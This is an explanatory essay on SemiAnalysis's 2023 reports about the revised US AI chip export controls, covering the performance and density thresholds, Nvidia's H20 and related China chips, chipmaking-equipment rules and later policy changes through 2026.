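# Daniel Nishball and SemiAnalysis on the October 2023 US chip export controls

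## The October 2023 rules and the two reports

On 7 October 2022 the United States began restricting the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, widened its rules on 17 October 2023. Daniel Nishball, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, co-wrote two reports on the revised rules within a month of their release. In the first, he and his co-authors argued that the new chip rules left Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, no way to make another product for the Chinese market, and that the rules on chipmaking equipment still had large gaps. In the second, they reported that Nvidia had designed three such products.

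The controls rest on a military argument. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. A year later, the agency's main concern was the training of frontier AI models, which it thought could improve the design and use of such weapons.

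### Nishball and SemiAnalysis

Nishball is Director of Research at SemiAnalysis. The firm's profile, *Dan Nishball*, lists his areas as networking and optical links, AI systems, and the economics of "neoclouds", the newer companies that rent out AI chips. It does not list export controls, though his later articles include one on a large Huawei computing system that competes with Nvidia's.

SemiAnalysis covers the whole chip and AI supply chain, from factory equipment to the models that run on the finished chips. Its newsletter now has more than 318,000 subscribers, and the firm also sells consulting and detailed data models of the industry. SemiAnalysis' *Core Research* describes a separate paid service for investors, chip companies, large cloud companies and policy teams. The service explains what each development means for company earnings, and the firm counts predictive modelling of export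 controls among its methods.

Both reports on the October 2023 rules reflect that business. A good part of the first concerns how much revenue the equipment makers ASML and Lam Research earn in China and whether it will last. The second gives a revised quarterly forecast for Nvidia and reminds readers that SemiAnalysis's model had for many months assumed a ban on Nvidia's existing China chips. Clients of this kind want a firm prediction they can act on, which probably explains some of the bluntness in both reports.

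The first report, *Wafer Wars*, came out on 24 October 2023, a week after the rules. It is by Dylan Patel, Myron Xie, Nishball and Wega Chu, and is cited here as Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023). Only paying subscribers can read its last part, on Chinese retaliation; the rest is free. The second report, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), followed on 9 November. Only its opening is free. The full specifications of the three chips are behind the paywall, and the wider public knows them through press reports. The bylines do not show who did which part, so the claims in each report belong jointly to everyone named on it.

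### The 2022 test and Nvidia's answer to it

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it met two thresholds, one of which was for computing speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the number of operations a chip could perform per second, in trillions, and multiplied it by the bit length of the numbers involved. A result of 4800 or more met the threshold. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable, since many chips can do about twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long.

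A chip crossed the other line if it could exchange 600 gigabytes per second or more with other chips, adding up all its connections in both directions. BIS left out connections to volatile memory, the working memory from which a chip draws its data. The test therefore did not cover memory bandwidth, which is how much data a chip can move from its memory to its processing units each second.

According to the reconstruction in *Where the Chips Fall*, an account of the controls by the Washington think tank CSIS, officials included communication because they thought AI capability came from raw processing power together with the ability to network many processors. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that must constantly swap intermediate results, and a fast chip with slow connections spends part of its time waiting.

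The earlier rule restricted a chip only if it reached both the computing-speed threshold and the communication-rate threshold. A designer could therefore leave the computing speed alone, reduce the communication rate to just under 600 gigabytes per second, and sell the chip without a licence. Nvidia did this with its two leading data-centre chips, the A100 and the H100, and called the versions for China the A800 and the H800. According to Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, the China versions kept all the computing speed and memory bandwidth of the originals, and Nvidia only slowed NVLink, its connection between chips, to 400 gigabytes per second. CSIS gives 300 for the H800, but both figures are well below the legal threshold.

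SemiAnalysis argued in that article, which appeared on 12 September 2023 and which Nishball did not co-write, that the slower link did very little harm. It said that most of the usual ways of splitting a training job across chips run well enough at 400 gigabytes per second, and that in the largest H100 systems each chip exchanges only 50 gigabytes per second with chips outside its own server, a twelfth of the legal limit. To show how loose the test was, it described a hypothetical chip that China could have imported legally, with ten times the computing speed of the H100, five times its memory bandwidth and 500 gigabytes per second of communication.

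Patel and colleagues concluded in September that the export controls were failing. Besides the A800 and H800, they cited Huawei's newly released phone, which had an advanced processor made in China, and the billions of dollars of equipment that Chinese factories were still importing. They forecast that China would have over a million Nvidia chips of A100 class or better by the end of 2024. Six weeks later, in *Wafer Wars*, SemiAnalysis estimated that hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s had already been shipped to China. Both figures are the firm's own, but the Bureau of Industry and Security had by then reached a similar view on the technical point, writing in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the 2022 limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

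### What the 2023 chip rule changed

BIS released the revised chip rule on 17 October 2023, together with a companion rule on chipmaking equipment. The chip rule took effect on 17 November. It dropped the communication test, which alone brought the A800 and H800 under control because their computing speed had always exceeded the 4800 threshold. Patel and colleagues noted that the change also covered chips from Nvidia's rivals, including Intel's Gaudi 2 and AMD's MI250X.

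In place of the old pair of tests BIS put two measures of computing. The first is total processing performance (TPP), a tidier version of the 2022 speed measure:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and these computations make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers conventionally count each one as two operations in their data sheets. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP applies. For chips that can run faster by skipping zeros in the data, BIS uses the slower rate without skipping. The threshold remains 4800, so a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit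 numbers still reaches it.

The second measure is new:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area, in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon on which a chip's circuits are made. The applicable area covers all logic dies made with non-planar transistors. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and emerging technology, says this typically means manufacturing processes of 16 nanometres or below. It also reports that Thea Kendler, then an assistant secretary of commerce, clarified at a briefing on 6 November 2023 that the whole logic die counts, including the caches that hold data on it, but separate stacks of memory packaged beside it do not.

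BIS said the density test was needed because buyers could otherwise get around a limit on TPP by combining a larger number of smaller data-centre chips to get the same computing power. For example, a chip with a TPP of 4800 and a die area of 810 square millimetres has a density of about 5.93. If the designer sold it as three separate chips, each with a third of the performance and a third of the area, each would have a TPP of only 1600, far below the main threshold, and the three wired together would provide much of the original's performance. But each would still have a density of about 5.93, because performance and area would shrink together. BIS requires a full licence for chips with a TPP of at least 1600 and a density of at least 5.92, so all three would need one.

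CSET suggests a further purpose for the density threshold. Officials probably wanted to lower the TPP limit to 1600, but that change alone would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips. Density is a rough proxy for how modern a chip is, because newer designs and manufacturing processes fit more computing into each square millimetre. Adding a density threshold let BIS control smaller modern chips while leaving many older ones alone. BIS did not explain it in those terms, but CSET's inference fits the thresholds well.

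For chips that a company designs or markets for data centres, the thresholds produce these tiers:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for export to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4800 or more | Any | Full licence |
| 1600 or more | 5.92 or more | Full licence |
| 2400 to under 4800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Prior notification |
| 1600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Prior notification |

If a chip fits more than one row, the stricter requirement applies. A chip with a TPP below 1600 is free of these controls at any performance density. A chip with a TPP between 1600 and 2400 is free of them if its density is under 3.2, and one between 2400 and 4800 if its density is under 1.6. To offer more total performance without a licence or a notification, a designer must therefore use more silicon per unit of performance.

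A full licence for China is hard to get, because BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Prior notification is less demanding. The exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then have 25 calendar days to review the case, and they can refuse it. Sales to military users do not qualify. CSET called the procedure an expedited licence and noted at the time that nobody outside the government knew what standard officials would apply.

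Chips for other uses, such as gaming, are outside the controls if their TPP is below 4800, whatever their density. At 4800 or above, they need only prior notification. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, is in this second group. A company cannot avoid the data-centre tiers just by relabelling a product, since BIS looks at how the chip is designed as well as how it is marketed. Dividing a processor into several small dies in one package, or mounting several chips on one circuit board, does not help either, because the exporter has to calculate TPP and density for the whole assembly, as CSET explains.

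BIS also extended the 2022 chip controls from China and Macau to 43 more countries, to stop buyers from routing chips through third parties. Sales of the most capable chips to companies headquartered in China now required a licence even when the buyer was a foreign subsidiary. These companies could still rent time on such chips from foreign cloud companies, a gap that CSET expected BIS to address in a later revision.

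### How the first report read the rule

In *Wafer Wars*, Patel and colleagues describe the purpose of the density test much as BIS does, but they were surprised by how much it covered. They wrote that Nvidia's L4 was blocked because of its density, although they considered it well below the level that even China hawks wanted to restrict. They also thought the market had not expected the rule to cover the L40S, which many Taiwanese suppliers had hoped to ship to China once the A800 and H800 were no longer available.

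Their summary of the thresholds is looser than the law. They give the density figures as "5.92 for an absolute ban and 3.2 for license" and add that there are also a few tiers of performance. At 5.92 the law requires a licence. BIS will probably deny one for China, so "ban" fairly describes the likely outcome but not the legal text. At 3.2 the law requires prior notification. The summary also leaves out the band that starts at a density of 1.6. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 3000 and a density of 2 would look free to export on the report's figures, but the seller would have to notify BIS and wait. The density thresholds apply only to chips with a TPP of at least 1600.

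The authors judged the new chip restrictions very strong and thought they closed most of the loopholes. They had to qualify that judgment sixteen days later, when their second report revealed Nvidia's H20 and two lesser chips for China. They found the changes to the equipment rules much less effective, with enough loopholes for toolmakers to keep shipping tens of billions of dollars of machines to Chinese factories.

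## Could Nvidia design another chip for China?

In the week after the rules came out, many people asked SemiAnalysis whether Nvidia could make another special chip for China. Patel and colleagues answered on 24 October that "Nvidia has no way to really game these rules", even with an entirely new design. They argued that the density limit would force the company back to something like the V100, a data-centre chip from 2017 made on a 12-nanometre process. Adding blank silicon to make a die larger would not help, because the regulation accounted for that. They concluded that the rule banned every high-performance AI chip then in development, and that large transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, could not run efficiently on the hardware it still permitted.

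Dylan Patel had sounded just as sure four days earlier on the podcast ChinaTalk. In the transcript, which Pagoda Capital News (2023) published as *New Export Controls!*, Patel called the rule "near perfect" at closing the old rule's gaps and doubted that a China version of a chip could come close to the original's performance. The host, Jordan Schneider, had warned listeners that it was irresponsible to record so soon and that the speakers' views were half-baked. Another guest, the analyst Doug O'Laughlin, thought the real obstacle for Nvidia was the "memory bandwidth restriction". The rule contains no such restriction, which turned out to matter a great deal.

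### The three new chips

On 9 November Patel and colleagues withdrew the forecast. They wrote that they had thought the government had closed every conceivable loophole, but to their surprise Nvidia had still found a way to sell fast chips to China. The company already had samples of three new products, the H20, L20 and L2, and would begin mass production within a month. Patel attributed the information to a "Taiwan source", according to Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia skirts latest US export rules with new GPUs*, and Nvidia declined to comment. The chips did exist, and in April 2025 IFP, a Washington technology policy think tank, gave the same computing speeds for the H20.

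The figures below for the three new chips come from Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*. The V100 and H100 figures follow from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Requirement for China, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 | None |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.13 | 0.86 | None |
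| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | 0.3 | None |
| V100 (2017) | 2,000 | 2.45 | 0.9 | None |
| H100 | about 15,800 | about 19.4 | 3.35 | Full licence |

The H20 can do 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 (296 × 8). An uncontrolled chip with that TPP must have a density under 3.2, so the H20 passes at 2.9. If its TPP were 32 points higher, the density limit would drop to 1.6. The L20, with a TPP of 1,912 (239 × 8), also passes because its density is 2% below the 3.2 limit. The L2 has a density of 5.2, but it passes because its TPP of 1,544 (193 × 8) is below 1,600, where density does not matter.

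Such small margins are plainly deliberate. SemiAnalysis used the word "circumvent" in its headline, and the analyst Patrick Moorhead objected to similar press stories because he thought they implied that Nvidia was trying to trick the government. According to Tom's Hardware, he argued that the new chips complied with the rules and that Nvidia had far too much to lose by breaking them. He was right about the law, but whether the chips defeated the purpose of the rules is a separate question that depends on what buyers could do with them.

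The V100 forecast was nearly right on the arithmetic. A V100 performs 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,000, and its die measures 815 square millimetres. The H20's TPP is only 18% higher. Nvidia could hardly have gone further with one die without having to notify officials. At a TPP of 2,400, keeping the density below 1.6 takes more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, and standard lithography tools cannot print a die larger than about 858. In the notification tier, a die the size of the H20's could have had a TPP of almost 4,800, twice the H20's, but officials could then have refused each sale.

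In the October report, Patel and colleagues also predicted that the government would grant the licence for the RTX 4090, a gaming card whose TPP of 5,280 put it in the notification tier. But at the end of December 2023 Nvidia launched a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, which suggests that the prediction was wrong.

### Why the argument failed

Patel and colleagues made two mistakes, one about die area and one about what limits an AI chip in use.

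They assumed that a designer could not use idle silicon to lower performance density. But the whole logic die counts towards the area, including any parts that are disabled. CSET notes that manufacturers often reduce a chip's performance during testing and packaging, so a finished chip can have a lower TPP than its bare die. Nvidia could therefore disable some of the processing units on a large modern die, which would lower TPP without reducing the area.

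Nvidia built the H20 on the GH100, the same die as the H100. The H20's TPP is 85% lower than the H100's, down from about 15,800 to 2,368. Density falls by the same proportion, from about 19.4 to 2.9, because the die area is still 814 square millimetres. The L20 and L2 also use existing dies, which probably explains how Nvidia had samples ready within about three weeks of the rule. SemiAnalysis had asked in its October report what a "clean sheet" design could achieve, but Nvidia did not need one.

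The authors may have had a narrower trick in mind when they wrote that the regulation accounted for blank silicon. A designer cannot pad a package with cheap old silicon, because dies made with older, planar transistors do not count towards the area, but idle parts of a modern die do. Leaving parts idle is an expensive way to comply, since Nvidia has to make a full-size advanced die and sell only a fraction of its computing power, but Chinese customers were willing to pay for it.

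They also wrongly inferred from a low TPP that large transformers would run badly. TPP measures arithmetic speed. The rule put no limit on memory bandwidth, and BIS had just dropped its limit on communication between chips. Nvidia's H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and 4.0 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, both more than the H100, and a 900-gigabyte-per-second link to other chips. The A800 and H800, which the rule had just blocked, had less than half that link speed.

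### Is the H20 faster than the H100?

According to the second report, one of the new chips, the H20, was "over 20% faster than the H100 in LLM inference", that is, in running a trained large language model. The claim is right for some kinds of inference and badly wrong for others.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and when it serves only a few users, this takes most of its time. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each occupies 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads memory at 4.0 terabytes per second, so it needs 17.5 milliseconds to read the model and can produce at most 57 tokens per second for a single user. The H100 reads at 3.35 terabytes per second, so it needs 20.9 milliseconds and can produce at most 48. The H20 is therefore 19% faster, close to the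 figure SemiAnalysis gave. It also has 26 gigabytes of memory left for the data on earlier tokens that the model uses as it writes, compared with 10 on the H100.

When reading the user's prompt, the chip can process all the tokens at once, so arithmetic becomes the limit. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in this case, so a 10,000-token prompt takes 1.4 quadrillion. At peak speed, that takes the H20 4.7 seconds and the H100 0.7 seconds, making the H100 6.7 times faster. Its advantage in training is similar, because training is also mostly limited by arithmetic.

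The number of users served together, known as the batch size, determines which limit applies while the model writes. The chip reads the parameters once for the whole batch but does the arithmetic separately for each user. In *Ban the H20* (March 2025), Somala puts the H20 ahead by 20% in peak tokens per second "at low batch sizes", without giving a number. The example above allows a rough estimate. On the H20 the arithmetic takes 0.47 milliseconds per user, so with 37 users it takes as long as reading the model, and at about 44 users the H20 has lost its lead. The H100 can serve nearly 300 users before arithmetic limits its speed. These estimates assume peak speeds and leave out the data on earlier tokens. Long conversations involve much more reading, which would let the H20 keep its lead with more users. Real chips fall short of their peak arithmetic speed, which would make the H20 lose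 its lead with fewer users.

So the claim that the H20 is 20% faster at inference holds for small batches and long texts, but not for busy services that answer many short requests at once. Many later writers repeated the number without this condition, including IFP, which cited the SemiAnalysis report. Even with the condition, the H20 is a counterexample to the October claim that no permitted chip could run large transformers efficiently.

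### What happened to the H20

Chinese companies bought the H20 in large numbers. Somala cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia made over a million in 2024, most of which probably went to China. Orders rose again in early 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that rivalled leading American ones. By April, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth. IFP calculated that this was about 1.3 million chips, at roughly $12,000 each. Delivery of these chips would have more than doubled China's stock.

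According to the same analysis, the sales were probably already illegal. A separate US rule prohibits supplying even uncontrolled chips for a "supercomputer" in China, defined as a system with at least 200 petaflops of 32-bit computing power (200,000 trillion operations per second) within 41,600 cubic feet. About 2,700 H20s reach that level and fit easily in that space. To comply, the three buyers would have had to split their order among nearly 500 separate small clusters.

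IFP's evidence of a past breach concerns Tencent. Tencent's public code for its Hunyuan-Large model mentions H20s, though the instructions there cover only fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training. According to an independent analysis, Tencent also trained the model on H20s. IFP calculated that full training on fewer than 2,700 of them would have taken four to nine months, and probably nearer nine. DeepSeek trained a model of about the same size in under two months, so IFP thinks Tencent used a larger, prohibited cluster. That conclusion is reasonable, but the proof is weak because Tencent has not said how long the training took. The case does suggest that the H20, though best suited to inference, was good enough for some training of a large model.

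Shortly after IFP published this, in April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had stopped H20 exports, citing the supercomputer rule. Officials left the TPP and density thresholds unchanged. In July the Trump administration said it would allow sales again. By December, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the administration had approved only limited quantities, and Chinese regulators had banned H20 imports, apparently to help domestic chipmakers.

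### The H200

Later that month the US government went much further and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. Nvidia had not designed the H200 to fit the rules, and the chip's TPP is more than three times the 4800 threshold. What the two governments would approve now mattered more than what Nvidia could build under the thresholds, which was the question SemiAnalysis had tried to answer in October 2023.

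IFP expected Chinese companies to buy the H200 in significant volumes, since no domestic chip matched it and Beijing had not restricted it. But Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that deliveries were still negligible by July 2026, even though Washington had licensed more buyers. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that China granted case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. A week later, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*.

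Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That was about 2% of the $107.6 billion in total data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Kress also said that Nvidia's forecast included no more such sales, and the company has stopped shipping Hopper chips to China, according to the Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) adds that the sales had carried a 25% US tariff and that Beijing had been refusing most deliveries.

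### Should the rules limit memory bandwidth?

After the H20, the obvious fix was to control memory bandwidth, which the 2023 rule had left out. In April 2025, IFP proposed two ways to do this. BIS could restrict any data-centre chip packaged with a type of high-bandwidth memory that already needs a licence when sold separately, or it could add memory bandwidth as a third measure alongside TPP and density. The first option would reuse existing definitions, and the second would be easier to update.

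The argument for a limit is that companies now use inference to improve their models, both to generate training data and to let newer models reason at length before they answer. Somala adds that delay is harmful because old chips stay useful for inference much longer than for training, so buyers could keep using each H20 for years. IFP also pointed out that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, and that each H20 used factory capacity that could have gone to a better chip for an American buyer.

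There are good reasons to doubt that a bandwidth limit would work. How much bandwidth matters depends on the design of the model, which changes faster than regulations do, so a threshold that looked well chosen in 2025 might soon restrict the wrong chips. For example, DeepSeek has a technique that shrinks the stored data on earlier tokens by more than 90%, and Somala acknowledges that it makes arithmetic the main constraint for short and medium texts. A limit would also not affect the million or more H20s that Chinese companies probably already own.

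The commercial objection is that restrictions give the market to Chinese chipmakers. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that giving up China would be a disservice to the United States, and CSET had predicted in 2023 that the controls would push Chinese companies towards domestic products. IFP replies that Chinese factories cannot make nearly enough AI chips, so American chips add to China's supply and replace very few Chinese ones. Beijing has turned away the H20 and most H200s when it could have had them, and seems set on domestic chips whatever Washington allows. This weakens the commercial objection, but it also makes a bandwidth limit less urgent, at least while China refuses the chips it would cover.

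### Remote access and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, and quotes an export lawyer who thinks the training may have taken place in data centres abroad. The 2023 rule did not stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad.

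BIS restricted remote access to AI chips on 19 November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters anywhere now need a licence for controlled AI chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million TPP in total, at one site or across linked sites. Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days to obtain a licence. Far more money is at stake than in the H200 trade. The investment bank Jefferies estimates, according to Technopolis News, that the new rules could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year.

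The threshold is still based only on arithmetic performance, which leaves out memory bandwidth. Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s or 5,070 H20s, but the H20s would have eight times the combined memory bandwidth. The H20 figure is only for comparison, because the rule covers chips above the 2023 thresholds and the H20 is below them.

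## Did the equipment rules leave gaps?

The companion rule on chipmaking equipment also took effect on 17 November 2023. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) added many more kinds of machine to its control list, including tools for etching (removing material from a wafer), deposition (laying down thin films) and lithography (printing the circuit patterns). Most of the additions matched controls that Japan and the Netherlands had introduced a few months earlier. Patel and colleagues noticed that some of the American entries were copied word for word from translations of the Japanese ones.

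Anisotropic etching removes material mainly in one direction, usually straight down, while isotropic etching removes it in all directions and so can cut sideways underneath a layer. Nishball and SemiAnalysis reversed the two, describing anisotropic etching as sideways and isotropic etching as vertical. The newest transistors, called gate-all-around, need the sideways cut that isotropic etching makes. Manufacturers stack alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etch away the silicon-germanium to leave thin sheets of silicon that the transistor's gate can surround. The rule therefore covers isotropic tools that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon, and wet-etching tools that can do the same.

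The authors also wrote that the earlier rules had covered anisotropic etching. That appears to be wrong too, since the Bureau of Industry and Security says it lifted its control on those tools in 2015 and was now adding entries for both isotropic and anisotropic etching tools.

### How the lithography limit works

The most important addition concerned deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the older alternative to the extreme ultraviolet machines that China has never been able to buy. A DUV machine is controlled only if it can print features of 45 nanometres or less, by this formula:

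Minimum feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use. The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Immersion scanners, which hold water between the lens and the wafer, reach an aperture of 1.35, which gives a minimum feature size of about 36 nanometres. Dry scanners reach only about 0.93, for a minimum of about 52 nanometres, so they fall outside the control.

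A 7-nanometre process needs finer patterns than an immersion scanner can print in one exposure. Chipmakers therefore divide a layer's pattern between two or more masks and print them in turn, so that the second set of lines falls in the gaps left by the first. The result depends on overlay, which is how accurately the machine lines up one pattern with another. If the gaps should be 20 nanometres wide and the second set of lines lands 2 nanometres too far left, the gap to the left of each of those lines shrinks to 18 nanometres and the gap to the right grows to 22. Each further pass adds another chance of error, and if the errors are too large, the finished chip fails.

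The Dutch government had set its limit at an overlay of 1.5 nanometres, which covered ASML's NXT:2000i and newer scanners. The American rule added a band from 1.5 up to 2.4 nanometres, which includes ASML's older 1980i. According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC, Intel and SMIC had all used the 1980i for their 7-nanometre chips, so the Dutch limit alone didn't cover the most important tool.

ASML builds its scanners in the Netherlands, and US export law normally covers a foreign product bound for China only if at least a quarter of its value is American. For the 1980i band, BIS cut this threshold, known as the de minimis level, to zero, so any American content brought the machine under US law. ASML could hardly avoid American content, because it has bought several American companies and relies on American technology for its light source, among other things. The company at first said that the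 1980i was not restricted, according to the ChinaTalk transcript from Pagoda Capital News. On its earnings call the day after the rule came out, it accepted that the rule in principle covered the machine.

The zero threshold has two limits that Patel and colleagues did not mention. It does not apply if the exporting country has its own control on such machines, as Japan already did. It also covers only machines for making advanced logic chips (processors), defined as chips with non-planar transistors or made with a process of 16/14 nanometres or below. For a factory making advanced memory, the ordinary 25% threshold still applied, and a Dutch scanner could probably go there without a US licence.

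### The gap between mature and advanced fabs

A listed tool made in America needs a licence for any fab in China. But ASML's 1980i needed one only for an advanced-node fab, and most Chinese fabs are not advanced, so ASML could keep selling the newest versions to mature fabs. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, could keep receiving them at all its fabs except SN1 and SN2, the two where it made 7-nanometre chips.

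Patel and colleagues thought this was "much too lenient" because a company could equip a fab as a mature one and upgrade it later, or move tools from a mature fab to an advanced one. As an example of an upgrade, they gave CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. They wrote that CXMT was due to receive more than $7 billion of equipment and was clearly building technology the United States considered restricted.

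They also complained that the rule left several critical technologies "wide open". Besides DRAM manufacturing, they named hybrid bonding, which joins chips directly without solder; through-silicon vias, which connect stacked chips vertically; and co-packaged optics, which puts optical links in the same package as a processor. AI hardware depends on all of these to move data quickly.

Under the legal text, the gap was wider than the authors described. BIS applied its stricter controls to individual buildings, so a mature fab stayed outside them even if it shared a site with an advanced one. But an exporter who did not know whether a Chinese fab made advanced chips had to apply for a licence, and could not avoid this by choosing not to find out. This made it harder for a buyer to hide its plans from an American supplier. The licence requirement probably did little about Dutch scanners, which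 came under US law only if they were bound for advanced production.

BIS had already responded to a public comment warning that Chinese foundries might resell tools, or even whole production lines, to companies that make military products. The agency acknowledged the concern but replied that such transfers already required its permission, that toolmakers usually have staff on site, and that some licences require Chinese import certificates, which help officials spot diversion.

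These are reasonable safeguards against one company selling a scanner to another, but they are weaker when both fabs have the same owner. The staff on site also work for companies that profit from the sale. On ChinaTalk, O'Laughlin said he thought a small fab would need a new licence to sell a machine to SMIC, but he doubted that SMIC would keep a scanner bought for older chips away from its best production lines.

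ASML's managers replied that the vast majority of their DUV machines in China went to mature production, for electric vehicles, communications, industrial electronics and renewable energy. They expected the 1980i limit to affect only "a handful of fabs". Lam Research, the largest maker of etching tools, said it followed very strict guidelines and that customers probably misused mature tools much less than people feared. Patel and colleagues were openly sceptical, though they agreed that most shipments went to heavily subsidised mature fabs. The two sides disagreed about the remaining shipments, where even a few dozen scanners would be enough to matter.

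### What the sales figures show

In the quarter before the rule, China provided 46% of ASML's revenue and 48% of Lam's. Lam's sales there had doubled in three months, to $1.67 billion. Patel and colleagues assumed that two other large toolmakers, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, would report similar shares. They projected that the four companies together had sold China $8.7 billion of equipment that quarter, which would be 50% above the previous record, set in 2021.

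ASML estimated that the new controls would affect 10 to 15% of its full-year shipments to China. Patel and colleagues multiplied this by China's 46% share of revenue and concluded that the rules would have blocked only 5 to 7% of ASML's total revenue in that quarter. The arithmetic is right, but it applies a full-year estimate to a quarter inflated by rush orders. If customers were rushing to buy machines before they were banned, those machines probably made up more of their orders than usual. Over a normal year, the effect on total revenue would be smaller. China's share of ASML's revenue in 2024 was 36%, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025), which would put the effect at 3.6 to 5.4%.

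These figures are good evidence that the rules did not stop the flow of equipment and that Chinese buyers expected tighter ones. They cannot show that equipment was diverted to advanced chip production, because a toolmaker's accounts don't distinguish a scanner used in a car-chip fab from one bound for SMIC's 7-nanometre line. China would also buy many machines if it simply wanted to make more of its own mature chips.

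### Evidence from 2024 and 2025

A year later, SemiAnalysis's *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) described two SMIC buildings joined by a "wafer bridge", an overhead track that carries wafers automatically from one to the other. One building made advanced chips and was subject to US restrictions. The other could import equipment freely because it officially ran only older processes. With this arrangement, a company can send wafers from the restricted building to the tools in the other one without moving the tools.

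The authors found a similar pattern in a network of fabs that they linked to Huawei. A chip start-up called Pengjin, which was free to import nearly all Western equipment, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a restricted maker of advanced chips. They estimated that the Huawei network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Much of the evidence came from satellite photographs and company records. It is strong evidence that the companies could share tools, but the authors inferred that they did.

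CXMT's case was odder than the 2023 report suggested. The 2022 rule restricted DRAM with a half-pitch (a measure of how closely the memory cells sit) of 18 nanometres or less. According to the 2024 report, CXMT's process was restricted under that limit until the October 2023 rule changed how half-pitch was calculated, which put the process just above 18 nanometres. CXMT had not changed the process, so at least part of the gap came from the definition and not from a mature fab that later became advanced.

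The 2024 authors also pointed out a gap that *Wafer Wars* had missed. Lam could not ship an isotropic etching chamber from America to an advanced Chinese logic fab, but it could legally sell the same chamber from its factory in Malaysia if no American citizens or residents took part.

BIS acted on several of these points in December 2024. According to CSIS, it extended US law to foreign-made tools produced with American technology and created a category for tools useful for both old and new chips. It told exporters to treat a physical link to an advanced fab as a warning sign, a measure plainly aimed at the wafer bridge. It also restricted another 140 companies, including several in the Huawei network. These changes are the best evidence that the October 2023 rules left a gap, because the agency that wrote the rules tried to close it. But the new controls on foreign-made tools exempted 33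 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, on the grounds that they had adopted or would adopt their own controls.

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, gives the most detailed record of what China bought, using data from the five leading toolmakers. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with these companies in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. China bought 26% of the immersion scanners ASML sold in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. Once the Dutch limit took effect, Chinese orders for the two newest models, the 2050i and 2100i, fell to zero, while orders for the 1980i nearly tripled. Buyers switched to the best machine they could still get, much as Nvidia had designed its chips to fit just under the thresholds.

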